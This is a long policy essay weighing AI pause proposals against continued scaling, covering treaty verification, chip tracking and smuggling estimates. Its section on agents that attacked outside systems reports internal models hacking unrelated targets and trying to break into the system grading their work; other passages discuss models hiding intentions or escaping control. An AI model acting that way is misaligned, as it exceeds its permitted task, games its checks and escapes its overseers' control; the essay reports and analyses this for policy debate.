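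Transparency also has a drawback. In an online discussion that the AI Futures Project started about the scenario, one critic objected that publishing research would help someone find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, where nobody could monitor it. The critic wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared.

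### The politics they leave out

Friedman's main complaint is that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. An American president cannot simply reorganize an industry, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the lawsuits and the Senate has to approve treaties. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the strengths of both, so that America can suddenly direct its industry as China does and China can open its records as America does. He adds that the project's own assessment found much of the necessary inspection technology not started or behind schedule, yet the scenario has it working worldwide in about three years.

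There may also be no deal that both China and the US would sign. In the reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one commentator thought China might accept equality with the US but would never accept a deal that kept it permanently behind. Another added that the US would insist on staying ahead. Plan A proposes a compromise in which the US shares its methods but keeps its lead in compute. Kokotajlo concedes that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side and would not want a deal while they think so. He expects them to change their minds if they see AI systems getting out of control or realize they won't catch up.

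Supporters of the plan reply that politics can change very quickly. Mowshowitz points to Covid, when governments that would have dismissed stay-at-home orders in January were issuing them by March. Kokotajlo's example is the Trump administration, which went from opposing almost all AI regulation to using export controls against one of Anthropic's models. These examples are good evidence that governments can act drastically, but weaker evidence that a frightened government would choose this plan and carry it out well. The war games in which countries shut AI down too late suggest that it might not.

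Friedman would rather start small, with limited inspections, crisis hotlines and agreements on a few specific dangers, and treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. These steps are easier to imagine happening, but Friedman doesn't estimate whether they would make much difference, or come in time if superintelligence is only a few years away. Kokotajlo has moved partway towards this position. He now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies before approaching China, which he thinks is more plausible and a better strategy.

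### Shorter cases for a pause

PauseAI, a campaign group that started in 2023, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would enforce the treaty. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has argued that safety advocates should take their case to the public, because popular pressure widens the range of policies that politicians will consider.

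The campaigners describe the race in mostly realistic detail, but they describe the pause mainly by listing what would have to work. This is normal for a campaign, and it would be unfair to expect short campaign materials to cover loopholes in detail.

A common reply is that calling a pause unrealistic helps to make it so. Kokotajlo argues similarly that discussing an option can help get it considered. Mowshowitz answers "Not with that attitude" both to the objection that America would never agree and to the objection that China would never agree.

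The argument has some merit. Politicians do avoid ideas that everybody calls hopeless, and people who could have built support for a pause may not bother. But the argument only concerns whether governments adopt a pause. Enthusiasm might get a treaty signed, but it would not make the inspectors competent or stop the next president from withdrawing. Nor does the argument excuse forecasters from giving honest odds, which Plan A does while campaigning for its own proposal. Ngo has used the same argument against Plan A. He thinks it may help bring about distrust and racing between the US and China by treating them as the natural state of affairs.

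Alexander addresses people who dislike Plan A. He thinks holding back technology is usually a terrible idea, and says he had been close to despair because AI looked like an exception. Plan A appeals to him because a slowdown that still cures cancer by 2035 could satisfy nearly everyone. He asks critics what they expect the government to do instead once a crisis comes, and whether it would turn out better. He is right to ask this, but he should compare their answers with Plan A as a less wise America would run it.

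### How a pause would end

PauseAI would end its pause when people know how to build AI safely, but that doesn't settle who would decide that they know. Plan A is more specific. Its second pause begins at a level of AI that the authors think guards can still contain, and ends when alignment research has produced systems that experts trust. If that never happens, the pause can continue indefinitely. Alexander would be willing to wait until 2100 if the AI systems said they needed that long to be sure.

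Critics expect politics to override any condition for lifting a pause, but they disagree about whether the pause would last too long or end too soon. The anonymous antra, a main contributor at Anima Labs, thinks politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift. In the Plan A war games that ended in takeover, a new administration lifted the limits too soon. In either case, a written condition helps only if the government in power respects it.

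People who want a longer halt disagree with Kokotajlo's group about which plan is more fragile. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Plan S has a chance but doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects humans and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. The institute's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), might have to last for decades. Kokotajlo objects to Plan S mainly because he thinks no such deal would hold for that long. His objection is reasonable, but his own group gives Plan A only about even odds of lasting ten years in good condition.

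### The people who would run it

Antra makes a fuller case in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a conversation with a supporter of pausing who came away more wary of it. Antra argues that cheaters would gain a great deal. A country has to reveal a nuclear weapon to get much use from it, whereas AI is useful even in secret, so antra doubts that any ban on training would hold for more than three or four years. The officials in charge would also face bad incentives. Industries that AI threatens would lobby for rules that protect them, AI companies would lobby for loopholes, and careful plans would lose out to whatever was popular in the week after a disaster. Antra also fears that a pause would teach AI systems to see humans as adversaries.

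Under Plan A, a cheat would have only a small fraction of the world's compute, which answers the first point. The plan offers much less protection against lobbying. Publishing research lets outsiders spot a bad rule but can't make a legislature repeal it. The supporter in the conversation replied that political operators would do even more damage if nobody had prepared a plan before the crisis. That seems right, but it shows only that a prepared pause would be better than an improvised one.

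Antra then offered a hypothetical bet with a 50% chance of good regulation after a disaster and a 50% chance of regulation so bad that it permanently damages the prospects for alignment. Whether the bet is worth taking depends on how likely a good future is without it. If the chance of a good future is 80% with good regulation and 30% with bad regulation, the bet gives a 55% chance overall. That is attractive to someone who expects 40% without the bet and unattractive to someone who expects 70%.

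Antra agrees that AI is moving too fast, and expects that without a pause there will be accidents and companies will respond to them badly. But in the good future antra hopes for, a lab releases AI systems benevolent and capable enough to enter politics and quickly gather the power to improve government decisions. That also needs many things to go right, so antra's objection that a pause fails if even one of its weak points is real could apply to this path too. The two sides also differ over values, because antra would count as good some futures in which humans have lost control but many kinds of minds flourish.

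Critics also argue that a pause gives too much power to whoever enforces it. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, grants that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its controls on compute a recipe for it. Kokotajlo rejects this completely. Plan A has no global regulator, lets several companies in several countries reach the frontier, and makes them publish what values they train into their models. He thinks the greater danger is one company or president getting far ahead in a race and commanding an army of AI systems that nobody can match.

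These features answer the claim that Plan A sets up a single world authority. They don't fully answer the worry about national governments, which would control the data centres and decide what AI systems may do in them. The game that ended with an American dictator began from Plan A. Mowshowitz objects that Naam is comparing the plan with a world where AI races ahead and nothing goes seriously wrong. If so, Naam's comparison is flawed, but correcting it would not make the controls any safer.

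### Whether campaigning for a pause could backfire

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries mainly that safety advocates would get a different pause from the one they want. He expects a pause to appeal mostly to the radical wings of both American parties, which dislike AI for many reasons besides safety. The result could be a halt in the US alone, with no limits on chip sales abroad or on companies' internal use of their models. Safety advocates would then have tied their cause to a costly law that did little about the dangers they care about. He would rather they work for transparency rules first, then outside audits, then narrow measures for any remaining risks.

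One supporter of a pause answered that this requires a peculiar amount of influence, enough to make a pause popular but not enough to affect its contents. Leicht replied that his opponent's hopes were at least as peculiar. They needed a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress, and security officials strong enough to delay it until China joined but not to kill it. Leicht's combination seems less strange, because popularizing a demand takes less influence than controlling how legislators write it into law. His prediction about the contents is more doubtful, because an American bill to halt the building of data centres already includes a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without similar protections.

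The detailed plans do not settle this dispute, because they describe what governments should do but barely address what would happen if governments followed only half the advice. Leicht's alternative also has a gap. If an audit finds a model too dangerous to build, somebody has to stop the company from building it, and he does not specify a measure that would do this or explain why it would be easier to pass than a pause.

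## How arguments for continued scaling idealize scaling

Opponents of a pause rarely have to describe continued scaling, because it is already happening. This lets them skip over how it is likely to go. In their best essays, they list in detail what could go wrong with a pause but spend much less time on what could go wrong without one.

### Belrose's forecast

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay for the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that governments will probably never agree on a global pause that achieves what campaigners want. She also argued that a global pause would do harm even if they did agree, because the institutions enforcing it might become a permanent tyranny. The two arguments are consistent, but they can't both count in full against a pause, because a global pause could lead to tyranny only if governments agreed to it. If a global pause had a 5% chance of happening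 and a 20% chance of then leading to tyranny, the risk of tyranny by this route would be only 1%.

Belrose left the tyranny argument mostly to Matthew Barnett and focused on a pause in some Western countries, which seemed the most likely kind. Belrose insisted that readers "sharply distinguish the ideal pause policy" from the one governments would adopt, then forecast in detail what the adopted policy would look like. Besides illegal labs and loopholes, Belrose expected that safety researchers would need official permission to run experiments, that countries outside the pause would invest heavily in AI to get ahead, and that countries inside it might be tempted to go to war to stop them. Belrose also expected alignment research to suffer without stronger models to study, and capabilities to jump when the pause ended.

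The forecast for scaling is much more optimistic. In it, developers notice when a model misbehaves, correct it and try again, and because models improve gradually, each generation can help to align the next. Belrose supported this with a "white box" argument. Parents and dog trainers mostly get good results even though they cannot see or edit what happens inside a brain, while AI developers can read and change every number inside a model. The standard training method calculates how to adjust each number to improve the model's score, makes a small change, and repeats this many times. Belrose thought a model could hardly ever evade this method, because the method acts on the whole network, including any part involved in a secret plan to commit murder, and a plan that does not improve the score will tend to disappear.

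Someone can read every number in a model without understanding what the numbers do. Readers also objected that training shapes a model's behaviour only in the situations it covers. In 2023, no technique could reliably distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that would behave well only in training. Belrose agreed that everything depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and thought the evidence from language models was encouraging.

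Belrose supported optimism about scaling with evidence that developers can fix problems, but not with evidence that they will take the time to. Belrose's main reason for doubting that a global pause could happen was that countries would race to build AI, as they once raced to build the atomic bomb. If so, they would presumably also race without a pause, and developers in a hurry might skip the corrections Belrose was relying on. Belrose treated the race as an objection to pausing but not to scaling. Belrose could reply that gradual progress gives even hurried developers plenty of warning, and events since 2023 are a partial test of that.

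### Barnett on permanent bans and tyranny

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett worries that governments might pause AI and never lift the pause. He put the chance of this at 10% to 50%, counting any legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. Governments might ban it outright, or they might extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every plant. They might also regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it, which Barnett thought had roughly happened to nuclear power in the US.

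Barnett also listed moratoriums that ended quickly, including the 1974 one on combining DNA from different organisms. But he expected an AI pause to last, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions. He doubted that developers could supply such proof within decades if governments demanded it.

The tyranny argument builds on this.

1. A country that broke the agreement and built advanced AI could become enormously rich. Governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, where the rewards for going it alone are much smaller.
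2. Training keeps getting cheaper. Barnett thought a human-level model might eventually need about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two or three years, and by one estimate, better methods for computer vision halved the compute needed about every nine months.
3. Researchers can develop better methods in small experiments and share them online, so governments would have to police ideas as well as chips.
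4. A pause lasting more than a few decades would therefore probably need a global police state, and the damage to political culture might outlast it.

Barnett called this conclusion uncertain, and would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He took no firm position on short pauses. One critic answered that countries would rather give up a pause than live in a police state. If so, a pause would probably fail. Barnett pointed out that about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies. That is a good reason to take tyranny within a country seriously, but a worldwide tyranny seems harder to set up. Governments would have to cooperate or conquer one another, and Barnett thinks these same governments cannot agree on tax.

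His forecast for scaling relies on governments too. Even without a campaign, he expected every relevant country to regulate AI, monitor its training and use, and hold people liable for the harm they cause. That expectation is compatible with his fear of a permanent ban, because he gave the ban at most a 50% chance. But he didn't estimate the probability that governments would do too little.

Events have partly proved him right. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that by September 2026 an American administration hostile to regulation had set up a secret system that amounted to licensing frontier models, and Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits from 2028. Governments did react, though outsiders can't easily judge a secret system.

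Cheap training is also a problem for continued scaling. If almost anyone will eventually be able to train a human-level model for $1 million, that will happen sooner without a pause, and governments may then want the same surveillance to catch criminals and terrorists. Barnett took his description of the police state from an essay by Nick Bostrom about cheap, dangerous technologies in general. Continued scaling avoids this problem only if cheap AI turns out to be mostly harmless, or if well-behaved AI systems can restrain the others. Barnett was hopeful about this because he expected ordinary commercial pressure to make most AI systems more ethical than most people.

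### Benefits and the national lead

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more typical accelerationist case to a House committee in 2025. He said that American developers were under pressure from both European regulations and state laws, and that this would deny Americans the benefits of AI and make it harder to stay ahead of China. Thierer was arguing against regulation in general, but his reasoning would apply even more strongly to a pause.

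The burdens Thierer describes are realistic, since a company may well struggle to follow dozens of different state laws. In his account, the benefits arrive as long as nobody interferes. None of his three main points is about what AI itself might do wrong.

He also asked Congress for a moratorium, a "learning period" in which states could not regulate AI. His reasoning is close to the campaigners' argument for pausing AI, that people should learn more before taking a step they might regret. The objections to their pause also apply to his. A House bill that year would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Anyone who fears that a six-month halt to training would become permanent should also ask how easily Congress could have ended a ten-year halt to lawmaking if AI had done serious harm in the second year.

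The argument from the national lead has since become the usual objection to any slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) used it against Amodei four days after his first essay. One weakness is that a lead in AI is only useful to a country that can control its AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that even Amodei warns of AI systems escaping human control but treats them as obedient weapons when he turns to China. Supporters of racing sometimes add that a big lead would give America time to be careful, but using that time would require the kind of slowdown they oppose.

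### Amodei's middle position

Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models and wants the whole industry to build them more slowly. In September he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI systems were starting to do much of the work of building their successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two could now make AI much safer.

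In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments by developers, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and some control over the pace of AI as a whole. Under the speed limit, the most specific of these, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

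Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

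Amodei describes scaling more realistically than Thierer does. He says that commercial competition pushes companies towards carelessness, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying near the front. But he expects a "race to the top" to counteract this, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts good recruits because of it, and rivals then copy the practice to avoid losing people. His evidence is mainly his own hiring experience. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

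This may well work for visible practices that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for a large sacrifice, such as not training a model at all, because a rival that copied it would lose far more than a few recruits. Amodei also says that with the right choices, developers can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei doesn't argue for this claim, even though Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it.

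The embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders check whether companies keep their promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government sends them and can impose huge fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and he expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

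The terms Anthropic published in October partly address Karpf's criticism. The company can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. The terms do not give evaluators any power to stop a training run, though Amodei's proposed law might. He also says he wants the government to require evaluators at every frontier company, so Karpf's criticism applies mainly to the voluntary arrangement.

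### Whether pacing escapes the objections to a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He thinks pacing avoids these objections because progress would still feel fast and democracies would slow down by no more than their lead over China. He would protect that lead with export controls on chips. He also says Anthropic would stop if it decided AI could not be built safely.

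The first two reasons are objections to a long delay. A slowdown that postpones a cure for cancer by a year harms patients as much as a pause that postpones it by a year. A pause shorter than the lead over China would leave democracies ahead, just as pacing would. The third reason counts against giving up on AI altogether, but someone who believes that developers can build AI safely might still want them to stop for a year and work out how. So Amodei's reasons favour a short delay over a long one more than they favour pacing over pausing.

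Pacing has some advantages of its own. A company can begin alone, as Anthropic has, and even partial success is worth something. Researchers also keep getting new models to study. An American slowdown may slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out.

The later steps of Amodei's plan, coordination among democracies and then with China, face much the same feasibility problem as a pause. If China would accept a verified speed limit, it might accept a verified pause. In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. He would therefore accept an idealized pause but expects the real one to fall short. The same standard should apply to the last step of his own plan, coordination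 with China.

President Trump rejected pacing within days on the grounds that it would give China an advantage, as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. Amodei uses the same argument against a pause.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the voluntary wait is absurdly short. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI system that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait after each one would delay that system by 84 days, and only if nothing else moves forward during the waits. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what anyone else does.

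His arithmetic is a fair test of the 14 days, which Amodei himself calls a first small step. His alternative, that Anthropic stop alone and raise the alarm, needs testing too. Whether it would help depends on whether governments and other companies would respond or carry on without Anthropic.

### What happened to the safety frameworks

Most of these writers assume that companies will be careful, and the companies' own safety frameworks provide some evidence about whether they will be. A framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the protections the company will put in place when a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Anthropic said that by the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to following safety plans of some kind.

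The companies have kept some of these promises to their own disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of biological knowledge. OpenAI did something similar for its ChatGPT agent that July.

AI companies have also loosened their safety frameworks, sometimes just as the rules were about to apply. About a week before Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as long as this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

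The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its original framework's commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It now promises to delay only under narrower conditions. Its leaders argued that Anthropic stopping on its own would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. In return, the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

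Both companies weakened their commitments to allow for rivals being careless, which is when the public would most need these companies to be careful. This makes it harder to rely on Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence in building AI safely. A government that had promised to pause would face similar pressure to weaken its promise. The changes do not show that the companies never meant their promises. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise first, and outsiders can check the risk reports.

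Companies now also ask for binding rules, but their proposals have gaps too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a plan that OpenAI published in 2026 and found much more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments. Policymakers would have to create most of what the plan needs. Friedman made the same complaint about the inspection technology in Plan A, and it is just as serious here.

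### The agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked into other organizations' systems. In OpenAI's case, which was more serious, a large group of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. By Amodei's account, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the agents also tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and there was little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

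This is a problem for the white box argument. Belrose expected training to remove secret schemes because they would not improve a model's score, but breaking into the grader is a scheme that might. The incident suggests that good behaviour in training had not carried over as reliably as Belrose hoped, though one incident does not prove that alignment is failing in general.

Supporters of scaling can reasonably reply that people found these faults because companies were building the models. GPT-4 could not have behaved like this, so researchers who spent a long pause studying it would not have learned about the problem. Amodei compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The Center for American Progress reports that after the incidents, both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. This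 is roughly the cycle Belrose described, and it happened before anyone suffered serious harm.

The reply is stronger against a pause in 2023 than against one now. Researchers could keep studying the failures of today's models during a halt to training. To justify building the next generation immediately, supporters of scaling need to show that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the current one, or that waiting would do more harm than good.

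If the summer had passed without incidents, many advocates of continued scaling would have taken that as a sign that alignment was going well, so they cannot also treat the attack as good news about alignment. The response to the attack does count in their favour if the new safeguards work, and the behaviour of later models will help to show whether they do.

Building models to find their faults also works only if somebody notices the faults in time and people can recover from the damage. Belrose acknowledged this for sudden jumps in capability, which leave too little time to respond. Commercial pressure can shorten the time too. In July the companies themselves decided when their safeguards were good enough to resume training, and each had a strong financial reason to decide quickly.

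## Whether a pause, or safe scaling, could be enforced

People who doubt that a pause could be enforced often don't ask what governments would have to enforce to make scaling safe. A pause needs a limit on training that developers cannot secretly exceed, a way to track AI chips, and, if it lasts long, probably some limits on research. Safe scaling needs developers to stop thieves and foreign spies from copying their models, because a rival can remove the safeguards from a stolen model. It also needs safety rules that bind every leading company, or the careful ones will fall behind. If the plan relies on democracies staying ahead of China while scaling carefully, it usually needs export controls on chips as well.

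Enforcing safe scaling would take much of the same work as enforcing a pause. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is "largely the same as the infrastructure required to halt it". (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) He makes an exception for governments that would accept much less certainty, such as by relying on lawsuits or companies' own reports.

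That exception makes safe scaling look cheaper to enforce, but a pause that relied on company reports would be cheap to enforce too. There is still a good reason to want stricter checks on a pause, which is that companies and countries would lose more by complying with it than with ordinary safety rules, so they would have more reason to cheat.

### How a verified training limit would work

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is one of the most detailed designs. Aaron Scher and three colleagues, including Peter Barnett, published it in November 2025. The US and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. The draft counts chips in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. The agreement would work as follows.

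1. **Training limits.** Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission. The developer shows its code and data to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.
2. **Consolidation.** Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and makes sure it is in a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can go on using them for permitted work. Large data centres can stay where they are, but small clusters have to move.
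3. **Chip production.** Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. If they cannot monitor a factory, it stops making AI chips. The US and China can also cap yearly production so that nobody builds up a stockpile for a breakout.
4. **Chip use.** Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic show whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Chips have to exchange much more data during training, so slow connections between them make training harder. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
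5. **Research.** Countries ban research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and also the design of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, can continue. To check compliance, officials interview researchers and keep track of where they work.
6. **Detection and punishment.** Each country uses its own satellites and spies, and protects whistleblowers. A country has 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspicious site. Violations lead to sanctions first, and as a last resort to sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

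The plan's thresholds for cluster size and training compute are meant to work together. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster that size could train small models but would find it impractical to exceed the 10²⁴ limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in under three hours, so the plan puts the biggest sites under monitoring on the first day.

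The limit is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models.

Some parts of the plan look weak. The treaty text allows 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but the timetable in an appendix gives authorities two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. Surprise inspections need the agreement of a council whose only initial members are the US and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country would still have its spies, but inspectors could not enter the site. Reliable monitoring devices built into the chips are perhaps two to five years away, so until then the agreement would need people at the data centres.

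The draft also assumes that running existing models is safe. In August 2025 it was not obvious to its drafters that those models could contribute much to AI research. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI systems were starting to do much of that research. If he is right, chips running today's models could do the research that the treaty bans, and inspectors would need to know what the models were working on.

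Scher and his colleagues think their design would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. They also say that the political will did not exist and that it is hard to predict how well verification would work.

### Where the chips are

AI chips are unusually easy to monitor during production because so few companies make them and their essential parts. According to the MIRI draft, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes a machine those factories need, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, another essential part.

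A few companies also hold most of the finished chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Since 2022, about 72% of all AI compute has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Huawei, China's main chip designer, is expected to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

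The American government could therefore find most of the world's AI chips quickly, whether it wanted to stop training or only to inspect it. It is harder to estimate how many chips would stay hidden, but smuggling gives some idea.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

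The researchers reached this figure in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case was an indictment accusing employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The researchers lowered the chip total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. Their central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though they thought the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. They also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each seemed to sell, which gave 700,000.

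An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the figure for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips (CNAS 2025), which is consistent with Epoch's 169,000 for that year. Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Trade records give some separate support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

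### The same smuggling, judged by two standards

Some opponents and supporters of a pause hold treaties and export controls to different standards. Some opponents treat smuggling as proof that no treaty could keep track of chips, yet they rely on export controls to keep America ahead. Some supporters trust inspectors to find nearly every chip under a treaty, even though they consider export controls hopelessly easy to evade.

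Amodei comes close to the first position, since he calls a pause infeasible and wants export controls to protect the lead over China. He may mainly doubt that China would agree to a pause, in which case his views on chips are consistent. The MIRI draft comes close to the second. It says smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, yet it expects governments to find clusters of 17 H100s. It does acknowledge that the smallest clusters would be difficult to find, and it lists about a dozen methods for finding them.

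Other supporters of a pause rely on export controls themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" that combines export controls with chip registries, production caps and limits built into the hardware. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI is a co-author. Anyone who supports this design cannot consistently dismiss export controls as useless.

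The two tasks do differ, though, and the differences favour neither side overall.

| | Export controls to keep a lead | Chip tracking under a training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The US keeps far more compute than China | Nobody hides enough chips to train a dangerous model |
| Chips that matter | Mostly new exports | Every sizeable cluster, old or new |
| Help from China | None; reselling the chips is legal there | China declares its chips and admits inspectors |
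| Main way to fail | Smuggling and foreign cloud services | A government hiding its own project |

Export controls can preserve a lead even if many chips get past them. At the top of Epoch AI's range of estimates, China still had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the big American companies. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which is generally legal.

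Missing 1% of smuggled chips would be trivial for export controls but serious for a treaty that limits training. Suppose China signed the treaty and inspectors found 99% of the 660,000 smuggled H100s. Someone would have to gather the other 6,600 in one place with enough electricity, which would make them easier to spot, but together they could then exceed the 10²⁴ limit in about two days and reach 100 times that amount in about six months.

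On the other hand, a treaty would give inspectors much better tools. American officials are now trying to find chips in a country whose government has no reason to help them. Under a treaty, Chinese police could raid a smuggler's warehouse and Chinese tax officials could check who had bought what. But if the Chinese government itself cheated, it could hide chips far better than any smuggler.

Someone can consistently believe that export controls work well enough and a treaty would not, if they think a treaty leaves less room for error. They can also consistently believe the reverse, if they think a treaty would bring China's cooperation. But citing the 660,000 chips against one plan and ignoring them when defending the other is unequal scrutiny.

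Supporters of export controls also need to say what a lead over China is meant to achieve. Keeping China well behind may prevent it from dominating, but it would not prevent a careless Chinese company from training a dangerous model a year or two later. The smuggled chips amount to about as much compute as xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the time. If the danger is a model that nobody can control, safe scaling needs rules that also apply to Chinese companies, and the US would want some way to check that those companies were following them.

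### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they badly wanted to. He sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need much less compute; a catastrophically dangerous model being trained; such a model being released; AI systems that spread and survive without human help |
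| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society coming to depend on AI; a more divided world |
| Possible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; countries refusing inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |

Algorithmic progress could undermine a training limit even if every country complies. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years at the low estimate, or fewer than 200 in one year at the high estimate. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

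Running models is much harder to restrict than training them. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To stop people running a dangerous model, a government would therefore have to monitor what small clusters all over the world were doing.

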